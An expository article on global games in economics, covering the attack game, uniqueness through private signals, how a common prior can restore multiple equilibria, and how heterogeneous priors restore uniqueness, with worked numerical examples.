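# Global games when agents hold different priors: uniqueness, thresholds and the common-prior assumption

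## What is a global game, and what does a common prior add to it?

A global game is a game in which every player observes the payoffs with a little private noise. Economists apply the idea mostly to coordination games, where the payoff to an action rises as more people take it, such as withdrawing money from a shaky bank, selling a currency whose exchange rate a government is trying to hold, or joining a coup. Such games often have several equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently alone. For example, depositors may all run on a bank because they expect a run, or all leave their money in because they don't expect one. Under certain conditions, private noise about the payoffs leaves only one equilibrium.

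*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced the global game, in which chance draws the payoffs from a given class of games and each player observes the drawn game with some noise. The classic results also assume a common prior, meaning that before observing anything, all players hold the same beliefs about how likely the various payoffs are. The effect of that assumption is easiest to see in an example, the attack game.

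### The attack game

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) uses the name "regime change" for games in which a status quo falls once a large enough fraction of agents attacks it. The version below is from *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (Kuhle, 2013). Each of a continuum of agents, none of whom can affect the outcome alone, either attacks the status quo or refrains. The fundamental, θ, is the strength of the status quo, and the attack succeeds when the share of agents who attack, A, exceeds θ. Attacking costs c, a number between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the attack succeeds and nothing if it fails. Refraining pays 0. The expected gain from attacking is therefore the probability of success minus c, so an agent attacks when she puts that probability above c. θ could be the central bank's reserves in a currency crisis, or a firm's financial strength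 in a run on its debt.

Suppose first that θ is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If θ is below 0, an attack succeeds however few take part, and everyone attacks. If θ is 1 or more, even a unanimous attack fails, and everyone refrains. In between, there are two equilibria in pure strategies. Take c = 0.4 and θ = 0.3. If everyone attacks, A is 1, the status quo falls and each attacker nets 0.6, more than the 0 from staying out. If no one attacks, anyone who attacked alone would fail and lose 0.4. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, interpret these three ranges as coups that are inevitable, coups that are impossible, and coups that succeed only if enough people join.

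In the middle zone, a theory with two equilibria cannot explain why an attack comes when it does. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) notes that by most accounts the European exchange rate system was ripe for attack for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) traces the multiplicity to two simplifying assumptions that private signals remove: that the fundamental is common knowledge, and that agents in equilibrium are certain of what the others will do.

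### Private signals and the deletion of dominated strategies

Now each agent i sees only a signal, x_i = θ + noise. The noise is independent across agents and normal with mean 0 and precision α_x (one divided by the variance). For the moment the prior is flat, so every value of θ on the real line is equally likely before the signals arrive. A flat prior is not a true probability distribution, because its total would be infinite, but beliefs after a signal are well defined. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, treat the flat prior as the limit of increasingly diffuse priors. Under this prior, an agent with signal x_i believes that θ is normal with mean x_i and precision α_x.

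The argument for a single equilibrium starts with agents who get extreme signals. An agent with a very low signal thinks θ is so likely to be below 0 that she attacks whatever she expects the others to do, and an agent with a very high signal refrains whatever she expects them to do. These two ranges of signals are the dominance regions. Suppose c is still 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent with signal 0.025 believes θ is below 0 with probability 0.4, so everyone with a lower signal attacks. An agent with signal 1.025 believes θ is below 1 with probability 0.4, so everyone with a higher signal refrains.

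Every agent can work this out about the others, which changes the best choice for agents with less extreme signals. If all agents with signals below 0.025 attack, they are numerous enough on their own to bring down any status quo weaker than about 0.135. An agent whose signal is below 0.161 assigns a probability above 0.4 to θ being in that range, so she attacks too. Similarly, if nobody with a signal above 1.025 attacks, a status quo stronger than about 0.898 is safe, so agents with signals above 0.924 refrain. The same reasoning can then be repeated from these new thresholds.

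| Round of deletion | Agents attack if their signal is below | Agents refrain if their signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.025 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.924 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.854 |
| 4 | 0.334 | 0.803 |
| Limit | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The two boundaries converge to 0.625, so an agent with any other signal has only one action that survives the repeated deletion. This is a stronger result than a unique equilibrium, because it requires only that agents are rational and that their rationality is common knowledge, not that they guess each other's strategies correctly. Game theorists call actions that survive this kind of deletion rationalizable.

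Morris and Shin give the general conditions in their survey. The gain from acting must not fall as more people act, and it must move in only one direction as the fundamental rises. There must be dominance regions at both ends of the fundamental's range, and an agent who considers every share of participants equally likely must be indifferent at only one value of the fundamental. Oyama (2023) checks that the attack game meets these conditions in the lecture slides *Global Games I*. The dominance regions matter even when the noise is minute and θ is near 0.5, where nobody seriously thinks the status quo is doomed or invulnerable, because without them the first round of deletion would not eliminate any strategies.

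### The marginal agent

The limit can be found without going through the rounds. In the equilibrium, agents attack when their signal is below some cutoff x*, and the attack succeeds when θ is below some threshold θ*. The marginal agent, whose signal is exactly x*, must be indifferent, so she puts probability c on success. To find the limit, we need to know what she believes about the size of the attack.

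If the true state is θ, the share of agents with signals below x* is

A(θ) = Φ(√α_x (x* − θ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The marginal agent believes that θ is normal with mean x* and precision α_x, so for her the quantity inside the brackets is a standard normal variable. Putting a random variable through its own distribution function always yields a uniform distribution. Her belief about A is therefore uniform between 0 and 1: she thinks it as likely that 10% or fewer attack as that 90% or more do. The noise need not be normal for this, since any continuous distribution gives the same result.

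The rest is short. At the threshold the attack is just large enough, so A(θ*) = θ*. Because A falls as θ rises, the attack succeeds exactly when A is above θ*, and the marginal agent gives that event probability 1 − θ*. Setting this equal to the cost gives

θ* = 1 − c.

With c = 0.4, the status quo falls whenever θ is below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 1 it survives, although a unanimous attack would have succeeded and left every attacker better off. A higher cost of attacking lowers the threshold θ*, so the status quo survives at more values of θ. The threshold does not depend on the precision of the signals, but the cutoff x* = θ* − Φ⁻¹(c)/√α_x does. The cutoff is 0.625 in the table and approaches 0.6 as the noise vanishes.

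The uniform belief arises because, under a flat prior, an agent learns nothing from her signal about its rank among all the signals. Whatever signal she sees, she thinks another agent is as likely as not to have seen a lower one. Morris and Shin's survey turns this into a shortcut in which each player estimates θ from her signal, supposes that every share of participants is equally likely, and chooses the better action. They call such beliefs Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown events as equally probable. The uniform belief is correct only at the cutoff. In the example, an agent with signal 0.3 actually expects about 99% of the others to attack. She attacks under either belief, so the shortcut works, at least when signals are precise enough that x* and θ* nearly coincide.

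### From two players to a currency attack

Carlsson and van Damme proved their result for games with two players and two actions. As the noise vanishes, deleting dominated strategies forces the players to follow risk dominance, a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed for choosing among equilibria. In a symmetric game of this size, the risk-dominant action is the best response to a uniform belief about what the other player will do (Yildiz, *Global Games*, MIT lecture slides). In Carlsson and van Damme's example, two players decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. When both know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria. With noisy signals, each invests only when her signal is above 1/2, because a player at that threshold thinks the other is equally likely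 to invest or stay out. Both would gain from investing together at any θ above 0, so risk dominance selects the worse outcome for both when θ is between 0 and 1/2.

Morris and Shin's currency paper extended the argument to a continuum of speculators. A government pegs its exchange rate at e*. Without the peg, the rate would be f(θ), which rises with the strength of the economy, θ. A speculator can sell the currency short at a transaction cost t. She gains e* − f(θ) − t if the government abandons the peg and loses t if it holds. Defending the peg costs the government more when more speculators sell and less when θ is high, so it abandons the peg once the share of speculators selling reaches a critical level a(θ). If speculators know θ, the currency is unstable when θ is low, stable when θ is high and "ripe for attack" in between. Morris and Shin then let each speculator see a signal drawn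 uniformly from within a small distance ε of θ, and proved that there is a single θ* such that, in any equilibrium, the government abandons the peg if and only if θ is at or below θ*.

Small noise has this large effect because it destroys common knowledge. A speculator knows that the currency is not in the unstable zone if her signal exceeds the zone's upper edge by ε. To know that the others know it, she needs a margin of 3ε, and each further layer of "everyone knows that" requires another 2ε. Suppose the edge is at 0.2, ε is 0.01 and the lowest signal anyone sees is 0.5. Fifteen layers hold but the sixteenth fails, so it is not common knowledge that the currency is sound, even though every speculator knows it is.

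The paper's second theorem, a formula for θ* when the noise vanishes, contains a mistake. The correct condition, which appears in Yildiz's slides, is (1 − a(θ*))(e* − f(θ*)) = t. Morris and Shin instead give f(θ*) = e* − 2t, because they assume the marginal speculator finds the peg's collapse and its survival equally likely. But her uniform belief is about the share who sell, and the peg collapses if that share exceeds a(θ*), which has probability 1 − a(θ*), not one half in general. Under the correct condition, more hot money lowers a and so makes a crisis more likely, however precise the information. Morris and Shin had concluded from their formula that the quantity of hot money hardly moves the threshold when speculators are well informed. In the attack game, a(θ) = θ and the gain from success is 1, so the condition reduces to 1 − θ* = c.

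Economists now use the method mainly to get a single prediction from models that would otherwise give two. Anand and König (2026), in *Multiple equilibria?*, a survey for Germany's central bank, argue that a model with several equilibria is less useful for policy. With one equilibrium, an analyst can ask how far liquidity support, disclosure rules or capital surcharges would lower the chance of a bank run. The survey starts with an attack game between identical players, then adds groups of different players and linked institutions, and ends with games played over time. Baker and colleagues turn the attack game into a statistical model of coups that they can estimate from country data. Their plotters gain b from a successful coup and lose k in a failed one, so the calculation above gives a threshold of b/(b + k) when signals are very precise.

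However, uniqueness can fail when the conditions on payoffs do not hold. Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, add one large investor who can defend a currency peg, at a cost, without the speculators seeing it. He defends it only when his own signal is intermediate, because a very weak peg cannot be saved and a strong one needs no help. As a result, a speculator's prospects no longer worsen steadily as the cutoff rises. With an attack cost of 0.919 and a nearly flat prior, they prove that there are exactly three equilibria in cutoff strategies. In these equilibria, an undefended peg collapses if its strength is below about 0.004, 0.044 and 0.081 respectively. In the last, the investor never acts, and the threshold is the usual 1 − c.

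### What a common prior is

The flat prior is convenient, but people usually have some idea of θ before any signal arrives. Suppose an agent starts from a normal prior with mean μ and precision α_p, and then sees a signal x with precision α_x. Bayes' rule gives her a new normal belief with

mean = (α_x x + α_p μ) / (α_x + α_p) and precision = α_x + α_p.

The new estimate is an average of the signal and the prior mean, weighted by precision. If her prior mean is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 (precision 4), and she sees a signal of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1 (precision 100), her new estimate is about 0.692. Setting the prior precision α_p to zero brings back the flat prior, where the estimate is just the signal.

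Agents have a common prior when they all derive their beliefs from the same probability distribution over θ and everyone's signals, with each agent conditioning on her own signal. With normal distributions, this means that every agent starts from the same μ and the same α_p. Two agents then disagree about θ only if they have seen different signals. With heterogeneous priors, agent i has her own μ_i. The agents know that their priors differ, and none of them treats another's prior as evidence about θ.

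Two people can disagree because they have different information or because they have different priors. Suppose Ana and Ben are guessing how many minutes late a train will be, and each gives a tip from a fellow passenger the same weight as their own prior expectation. If both start by expecting 10 minutes, and Ana hears 4 while Ben hears 16, Ana moves to 7 and Ben to 13. If they then compare tips, each averages 10, 4 and 16, and they agree on 10. Now suppose Ana starts by expecting 4 minutes and Ben 16, and both hear the same passenger say 10. Ana again arrives at 7 and Ben at 13, but they have no new information to share, so they still disagree after talking.

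An observer who saw only the 7 and the 13 could not tell the two versions apart, but Ana can. In the first version, Ben's 13 gives her new information, because she can infer from it the tip he must have heard. In the second, it reflects only his prior, which she already knows. Kuhle's model contains both kinds of disagreement. Signals are private, while everyone knows the spread of priors, much as published exchange rate forecasts or credit ratings make differences of opinion public.

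None of this appears in the attack game with a flat prior, because the prior has no weight. Once α_p is positive, an agent's prior affects both her estimate of θ and her guess about the others' estimates. A common prior pulls everyone's estimate towards the same μ, and if it is precise enough relative to the signals, there can again be several equilibria. When priors differ, estimates are pulled towards different points, so to predict the size of an attack an agent has to consider the spread of the others' prior means as well as the noise in their signals.

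## Why can a shared prior bring several equilibria back?

Suppose the private signals carry no information, so all agents keep the same normal prior for θ, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Each agent then believes θ is below 1 with probability 0.84 and below 0 with probability 0.16. Let attacking cost 0.5. An agent who expects everyone to attack will join in, because the chance of success is 0.84, while one who expects nobody else to attack will stay out, because the chance is only 0.16. Everyone attacking and nobody attacking are therefore both equilibria, even though nobody knows θ.

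Uncertainty about θ is therefore not enough to ensure a unique equilibrium. The flat-prior argument relied on the marginal agent having no idea how her signal ranked among the others. Agents who all hold the same belief do not have this uncertainty about rank. When both the shared prior and the private signals carry some information, the number of equilibria depends on how precise each one is.

### The equation for the threshold

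Suppose all agents share a normal prior with mean μ and precision α_p, and each receives a private signal with precision α_x. As before, agents attack when their signal is below x*, and the attack succeeds when θ is below θ*. Two conditions determine x* and θ*.

The critical-mass condition, that the attack is just large enough at the threshold, is the same as under a flat prior:

Φ(√α_x (x* − θ*)) = θ*.

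The indifference condition changes, because the marginal agent's estimate of θ is no longer her signal but the weighted average m* = (α_x x* + α_p μ)/(α_x + α_p):

Φ(√(α_x + α_p) (θ* − m*)) = c.

Solving the indifference condition for x* and substituting the result into the critical-mass condition leaves one equation in θ*:

θ* = Φ( (α_p/√α_x)(θ* − μ) − √((α_x + α_p)/α_x) · Φ⁻¹(c) ).

If α_p is zero, the right-hand side is 1 − c, the flat-prior answer. Otherwise θ* appears on both sides. Plotted against θ*, the left side is a straight line with slope 1 and the right side is an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, so the two cross at least once. They can cross again only if the curve is somewhere steeper than the line. The curve's slope is α_p/√α_x times the standard normal density, which never exceeds 1/√(2π). The curve is therefore never steeper than the line if

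√α_x / α_p ≥ 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

If the ratio is smaller, then for any cost c some μ puts the steepest point of the curve on the line. The curve crosses the line from below at that point. It also starts above 0 and ends below 1, so it must cross the line twice more. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every μ and c if and only if the inequality holds. Kuhle credits this condition to Morris and Shin, and Angeletos and colleagues write it as α_x ≥ α_p²/(2π).

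### Where the square root comes from

If θ* rises by a small amount d, the marginal agent's estimate of θ must also rise by d to keep her indifferent. Her estimate is a weighted average of her signal and μ, and μ is fixed, so her signal must rise by d(1 + α_p/α_x). The signal cutoff therefore rises by d·α_p/α_x more than θ* does. The number of agents this adds to the attack depends on the ratio of that difference to the spread of signals, 1/√α_x, which is d·α_p/√α_x.

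Greater signal precision therefore weakens the pull of the prior in proportion to α_x, but it also bunches the agents' signals together, so a gap of a given size contains more agents. This bunching partly offsets the weaker pull, which leaves √α_x in place of α_x.

So comparing the two precisions directly can mislead. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, signals with a standard deviation as high as 0.63 satisfy the condition, even though they are less precise than the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the signals' standard deviation must be 0.025 or less.

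The figure 0.399 belongs to the attack game. In the bank-run model that Morris and Shin set out in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria*, a patient depositor who leaves her money in the bank gets the log return on the bank's investment minus the share of patient depositors who withdraw. There is one equilibrium for every prior mean if

(α_p²/α_x) · (α_x + α_p)/(2α_x + α_p) ≤ 2π.

The extra factor lies between 1/2 and 1, so this condition is easier to satisfy. With α_p = 4, uniqueness requires a signal precision of about 1.9 in the bank run and about 2.55 in the attack game. For more general payoffs that vary smoothly, Morris and Shin show in their survey that the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique if α_p²/α_x is below 2π(ε/K)². K is the most that the gain from acting can respond to participation, and ε is the least that it can respond to the fundamental. This condition requires more precise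 private signals when participation matters more relative to the fundamental.

### An example with three thresholds

Take α_x = 1, α_p = 4, c = 1/2 and μ = 1/2. The ratio √α_x/α_p is 0.25, so the condition fails. Because Φ⁻¹(1/2) is zero, the equation shrinks to

θ* = Φ(4(θ* − 1/2)),

which has three solutions, about 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. The corresponding signal cutoffs are −1.85, 0.5 and 2.85. Suppose θ turns out to be 0.5. About 99% of agents attack in the equilibrium with threshold 0.97, and fewer than 1% do in the equilibrium with threshold 0.03. Before any signals arrive, the status quo has an 83% chance of falling in the former and a 17% chance in the latter.

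When the threshold is 0.97, the marginal agent's signal is 2.85, which suggests a very strong status quo. But the prior is four times as precise as the signal, so she estimates θ at only 0.97. The others' signals scatter around θ, so she expects about 96% of them to have seen a lower number than she did and to attack. When the threshold is 0.03, she expects about 4% to attack. Under a flat prior she would expect half to attack in either case. Because she shares an informative prior with everyone else, she can tell that her signal is unusual and guess whether most of the others' signals are higher or lower. This makes the others' actions predictable enough for either a large attack or a small one to sustain itself.

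The equilibrium at 0.5 is unstable. If every agent expects the others to use a cutoff slightly above 0.5, her best reply is to raise her own cutoff above 0.5 by about 1.4 times that difference, so expectations move towards the equilibrium at 0.97. The two outer equilibria are stable under small changes in expectations.

### What a failed condition permits

A ratio below 0.399 allows several equilibria but doesn't guarantee them. If only the prior mean μ varies and the precisions and cost stay as in the example, there are several equilibria when μ is between about 0.41 and 0.59, and one otherwise. At μ = 0.7, for instance, the curve crosses the line only once, at a θ* of about 0.003, and attacks hardly ever succeed. With c = 0.4, the range of μ that gives several equilibria shifts to between 0.55 and 0.73. The range also widens as the ratio falls. For c = 1/2, it runs from 0.47 to 0.53 at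 a ratio of 0.33, and from 0.21 to 0.79 at a ratio of 0.1.

The inequality is thus sharp only as a condition for uniqueness at all values of μ and c together. Published versions differ in how clearly they state this. Morris and Shin write in their survey that there are several equilibria "for some values of" the prior mean. Angeletos and colleagues include the words "for all z", where z is their prior mean, in the text but omit them from the following proposition. If the inequality fails, an economist studying a particular market still has to solve the equation for θ* at that market's μ and c to find out whether there are several equilibria.

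### Why one threshold equilibrium is the only equilibrium

The count so far includes only equilibria in which every agent attacks when their signal is below a common cutoff. Agents could in principle follow other rules, such as attacking only at signals between 0.2 and 0.4. In a game of strategic complements, where attacking becomes more attractive as more people attack, these rules produce no further equilibria if there is only one threshold equilibrium.

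The proof, which Morris and Shin sketch in an appendix to their bank-run paper, uses the same deletion of dominated strategies as in the flat-prior case. Because of complementarity, an agent considering an attack does worst when only those already certain to attack take part, so each round depends only on the boundaries. The lower boundary rises to the lowest threshold equilibrium, and the upper boundary falls to the highest one. Every equilibrium, including any that don't use thresholds, must lie between the two boundaries. If only one threshold equilibrium exists, the boundaries meet and there is no other equilibrium.

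In the example, an agent attacks whatever the others do if her signal is below −2, and refrains whatever they do if it is above 3. Further rounds of elimination move these boundaries only to −1.85 and 2.85, where the process stops. When θ is 0.5, about 98% of agents have signals between these two values, and either action is rationalizable for them.

### How the prior mean moves a unique threshold

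When there is one equilibrium, the shared prior still affects where it lies. Raising μ lowers θ*, and the size of the effect is

dθ*/dμ = −s/(1 − s),

where s is the slope of the S-shaped curve at the crossing. The term s captures the direct pull of the prior on the attackers' estimates, and dividing by 1 − s adds the effect of each agent knowing that the prior pulls everybody else the same way. The table gives θ* for α_p = 4 and c = 1/2.

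| Signal precision α_x | Ratio √α_x/α_p | θ* if μ = 0.4 | θ* if μ = 0.5 | θ* if μ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.03, 0.5 or 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

In the middle row the equilibrium is always unique, but near μ = 0.5 the threshold moves about four times as far as the prior mean, in the opposite direction. With very precise signals, it moves only about a fifth as far.

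Andrew Atkeson, in a comment published with Morris and Shin's paper, illustrates the point with a crowd facing riot police. When the police are stronger on average, their strength is less likely to fall below any given threshold for a successful attack. Each rioter also expects fewer others to join, which lowers the threshold itself. In the middle row of the table, raising μ from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 42% if the threshold did not change. Because the threshold also falls, the chance drops to 23%.

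The same logic gives a testable prediction. Morris and Shin cite Gorton's 1988 study of American banking panics between 1863 and 1914, which found that depositors ran when the perceived riskiness of banks passed a critical level. In their model, for a given true state of the banks, more depositors withdraw when the shared prior is worse. Data that depositors could easily see at the time should therefore explain panics better than data they could not. The paper proposes this test but does not carry it out. Their survey cites indirect evidence from advertising. Chwe (1998) found that sellers of products people want partly because others buy them, such as computers or beer, pay more per viewer to reach very large audiences such as the Super Bowl's. A mass broadcast lets each viewer know that the others have seen the advertisement too.

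In Metz (2002), *Private and public information in self-fulfilling currency crises*, speculators start with a flat prior and then all see a public signal from the central bank. Their shared belief after that signal acts as a common prior, with the signal as its mean. When the public news is bad, more precise private signals lower the threshold, and a more precise public signal raises it. When the news is good, both effects reverse. In the table, raising the private precision α_x from 4 to 100 lowers θ* from 0.77 to 0.52 if μ is 0.4, and raises it from 0.23 to 0.48 if μ is 0.6. Earlier work by Heinemann and Illing, with private information alone, had suggested that better information always makes a crisis less likely.

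Metz states the result in terms of good and bad fundamentals because the public signal tends to be high when the economy is strong. But her propositions are about the signal, so a strong economy falls under the bad-news case if the public signal happens to be low. In her model, the central bank must choose the precision of its statistics before it learns the state of the economy, so it cannot know which case it will face.

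### When the prior and the signals both become exact

In Morris and Shin's *Coordination Risk and the Price of Debt*, circulated in 1999 and published in 2004, the shared prior matters however precise the private signals are. Morris and Shin summarise a version of the model in the bank-run paper. Each period, lenders decide whether to keep funding a project, which fails if the share who pull out exceeds its strength, r. A lender who stays receives 1 if the project survives and nothing if it fails. A lender who pulls out receives λ, which is between 0 and 1. Between periods, r takes a random step with variance Δ. Everyone sees last period's r exactly, so it is the mean of a shared prior with variance Δ. Each lender also gets a private signal with variance Δ².

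The ratio √α_x/α_p is then 1 for any Δ, and the equilibrium is unique. The point at which the project collapses solves the same equation as θ* above, with c replaced by 1 − λ. For very short periods and λ = 0.5, the collapse point is about 0.22 if last period's strength was 1, and 0.43 if it was 0.6. In a lender's own estimate, last period's value has a weight of only Δ/(1 + Δ), which is close to zero when periods are short. Last period's value still shifts the collapse point because, as Morris and Shin explain in the survey, each player who sees bad public news expects the others' signals to be slightly worse than her own.

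As the borrower weakens, the chance of collapse rises up to 1.66 times as fast as it would with a fixed collapse point. Morris and Shin suggest this could explain why standard option-pricing models overprice risky debt.

The debt model keeps the ratio constant by assuming that the private variance shrinks in proportion to the square of the prior variance. If the shared information improves faster than that, the ratio falls to zero and the range of prior means with several equilibria widens towards the whole interval from 0 to 1. Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, proved more generally that, as all signals become exact, the set of equilibria converges to that of the game with common knowledge whenever the public variance falls to zero at more than half the rate of the private variance.

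Hellwig relates this rate to common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge in which everyone thinks an event has at least probability p, everyone thinks with at least probability p that everyone does, and so on. Common p-belief converges to common knowledge under the same condition. An earlier working paper under the same title, Hellwig (2000), used such limits to challenge Morris and Shin's 1998 currency model, arguing that several equilibria survive as long as some valuable public information exists. The two results are compatible because Morris and Shin let private signals become exact while the prior stays fixed, which sends the ratio to infinity, whereas Hellwig lets shared information become exact as well.

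### After a failed attack

The condition also covers only a single attack. In the dynamic game of Angeletos and colleagues, agents can attack in every period for as long as the status quo stands, and each period they receive private signals precise enough to meet the condition. The first period has one equilibrium. But if the status quo survives that period, it becomes common knowledge that θ is above the first threshold.

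No agent can then believe that θ is below 0, however low her signal, so attacking is not a dominant strategy for anyone. The iterated deletion of dominated strategies can no longer start from the lowest signals, and there is always an equilibrium in which nobody ever attacks again. If the prior mean is high enough, there is also an equilibrium with a second attack once private information has become sufficiently precise, and continued private learning can support any number of equilibria, which differ in the number and timing of attacks.

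## What changes when agents' priors differ?

A precise prior brings back multiple equilibria only because all agents share it. Suppose signals carry no information, attacking costs 0.5, and each agent's prior for θ has a standard deviation of 0.5. When all agents have a prior mean of 0.5, everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria. Now suppose instead that prior means are normally distributed across agents with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.6, and that everyone knows this.

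The 20% of agents with a prior mean below 0 think the status quo will probably fall even if nobody attacks it, so they attack whatever the others do. The other agents can work this out, so they know that any status quo weaker than 0.2 will fall, and those with prior means between 0 and 0.2 attack too. That raises the share attacking to 31%, and the next two rounds raise it to 38% and 42%. The same reasoning works downward from agents with a prior mean above 1, who never attack. The two processes meet at 0.5, and agents with a prior mean below that attack. This is the only equilibrium, even though nobody has received any information about θ.

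With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.6, only 0.6% of agents have a prior mean below 0. Their attack draws in almost nobody else, and the rounds stop at about 0.7%. There are then three equilibria again, in which about 0.7%, 50% and 99.3% of agents attack. Enough disagreement can therefore make the equilibrium unique, as private signals do in the standard theory.

### The equation for the threshold

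Kuhle (2016, *Economic Theory Bulletin*) combines disagreement with private signals. Agent i's prior for θ is normal with mean μ_i and precision α_p, which is the same for all agents. The prior means are normally distributed across the population with mean E[μ] and standard deviation σ_μ, and this distribution is common knowledge. All agents face the same cost c. Each sees a private signal x_i = θ + ε_i/√α_x, where ε_i is a standard normal error independent of her prior.

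After seeing her signal, agent i believes that θ is normal with precision α_x + α_p and mean

ψ_i = (α_x x_i + α_p μ_i)/(α_x + α_p).

An agent's decision depends only on her estimate of θ. With α_x = 1 and α_p = 4, an agent with a prior mean of 0.3 and a signal of 0.9 has an estimate of 0.42, and so does one with a prior mean of 0.5 and a signal of 0.1. Since they hold the same belief about θ and know the same facts about everyone else's priors, they expect an attack of the same size and make the same choice.

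As before, the attack succeeds when θ is below some θ*, and an agent attacks if she puts the probability of that above c. This means she attacks if

ψ_i < θ* − Φ⁻¹(c)/√(α_x + α_p).

To find θ*, suppose the true state is exactly θ*, so that x_i = θ* + ε_i/√α_x. Substituting this into the estimate and collecting the terms in θ* on one side, agent i attacks if w_i < θ*, where

w_i = μ_i + (√α_x/α_p) ε_i + √(α_x + α_p) · Φ⁻¹(c)/α_p.

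w_i is the agent's tipping point. When the state is at the threshold, she joins the attack if the threshold is above w_i and stays out if it is below. In the numerical example, a signal error of one unit shifts an agent's tipping point by only 0.25, the same shift that a difference of 0.25 in her prior mean produces.

Tipping points follow a normal distribution across the population, because they are sums of normal variables. Their mean is

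m = E[μ] + √(α_x + α_p) · Φ⁻¹(c)/α_p,

and their standard deviation is the effective dispersion,

D = √(α_x/α_p² + σ_μ²).

At the threshold the attack is just large enough, so the share of agents with tipping points below θ* must equal θ*:

θ* = Φ((θ* − m)/D).

With σ_μ = 0 this is the common-prior equation in another arrangement. Disagreement enters only through D.

### When there is only one equilibrium

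Kuhle's main proposition is that the equilibrium is unique for every average prior and every cost if and only if

D ≥ 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The proof follows the one for a common prior. The right-hand side of the equation is an S-shaped curve in θ* whose slope is at most 1/(D√(2π)), so it crosses the 45-degree line only once if D is at least 0.399. If D is smaller, then for any cost there is an average prior E[μ] at which m equals 1/2. The steepest point of the curve then lies on the line, so the curve crosses it three times.

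Deleting dominated strategies also works as it did under a common prior, with estimates in place of signals, so if there is only one solution for θ*, every equilibrium again uses thresholds.

The two parts of D, signal precision relative to the prior and the spread of priors, can substitute for each other. When α_p is 4, uniqueness for all average priors and costs requires σ_μ to be at least 0.399 if signals carry no information, 0.311 if α_x is 1, and 0.185 if α_x is 2. Once α_x reaches about 2.55, uniqueness holds even without disagreement.

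If σ_μ is above 0.399, the equilibrium is unique however precise the prior and the signals are, because D never falls below σ_μ. This is the main difference from the common-prior case, where multiplicity always returns once the prior is precise enough, because √α_x/α_p shrinks to zero. When priors differ this much, agents still disagree about θ even when each is almost certain of its value, and this disagreement keeps the equilibrium unique.

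Attacks can decide the outcome only when θ is between 0 and 1. If disagreement is 0.399 and the average prior mean is 0.5, then 10.5% of agents have a prior mean below 0 and another 10.5% have one above 1. In a currency crisis, about a tenth of speculators would have to start out expecting the peg to collapse on its own, and another tenth expecting it to survive even if everyone sold. Disagreement on that scale may be common about a shaky firm or government, but it is a strong assumption where most participants agree that the outcome depends on what the others do.

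For any value of σ_μ, D grows without limit as private signals become arbitrarily precise, and θ* tends to 1 − c, as it does under a flat prior.

### The example with three thresholds, continued

With α_x = 1, α_p = 4 and c = 1/2, a common prior mean of 1/2 gave thresholds of 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. The table shows how this changes as agents' prior means start to differ but still average 1/2.

| σ_μ | D | θ* | Average priors that give several equilibria | Share of agents whose action depends on the equilibrium, if θ = 0.5 |
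|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.03, 0.5, 0.97 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.11, 0.5, 0.89 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.36, 0.5, 0.64 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.5 | none | 0% |

When the average prior is 1/2, modest disagreement changes little. With σ_μ = 0.2 there are still three equilibria, and if θ is 0.5, about 93% of agents attack in the highest and 7% in the lowest. But the range of average priors that allows three equilibria has already shrunk by nearly two-thirds. At σ_μ = 0.3, several equilibria exist only if the average prior is within about 0.001 of 1/2. Once σ_μ reaches about 0.311, there is one equilibrium whatever the average prior and the cost.

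The range in the fourth column comes from an exact condition. When D is below 0.399, there are three equilibria if and only if

|m − 1/2| < Φ(z) − 1/2 − Dz, where z = √(−2 ln(D√(2π))).

An economist with estimates of the precisions, the cost, and the average and spread of priors can check this without solving for θ*.

### Why disagreement thins out the moderates

Suppose everyone comes to expect a threshold that is 0.01 higher. Bringing down a status quo that is stronger by 0.01 takes an additional 1% of the population, so the expectation is correct only if the attack grows by that much. The only agents who change their minds are those whose tipping points lie in the 0.01 interval that the threshold has crossed. If they make up more than 1% of the population, the attack grows by more than it needs to, and people come to expect a still higher threshold. If they make up less than 1%, the attack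 falls short of what people expected, and the expected threshold falls back.

In the example with a common prior, an interval of width 0.01 at the centre of the distribution contains about 1.6% of agents. With σ_μ = 0.2 it contains 1.25%, and with σ_μ = 0.4 it contains 0.85%. Kuhle describes this as thinning out the agents with moderate beliefs, the only ones whose choice depends on what they expect others to do. Agents with tipping points below 0 attack at any possible threshold, and those with tipping points above 1 attack at none. Disagreement moves agents from the middle into these two groups and spreads the remaining moderates more thinly.

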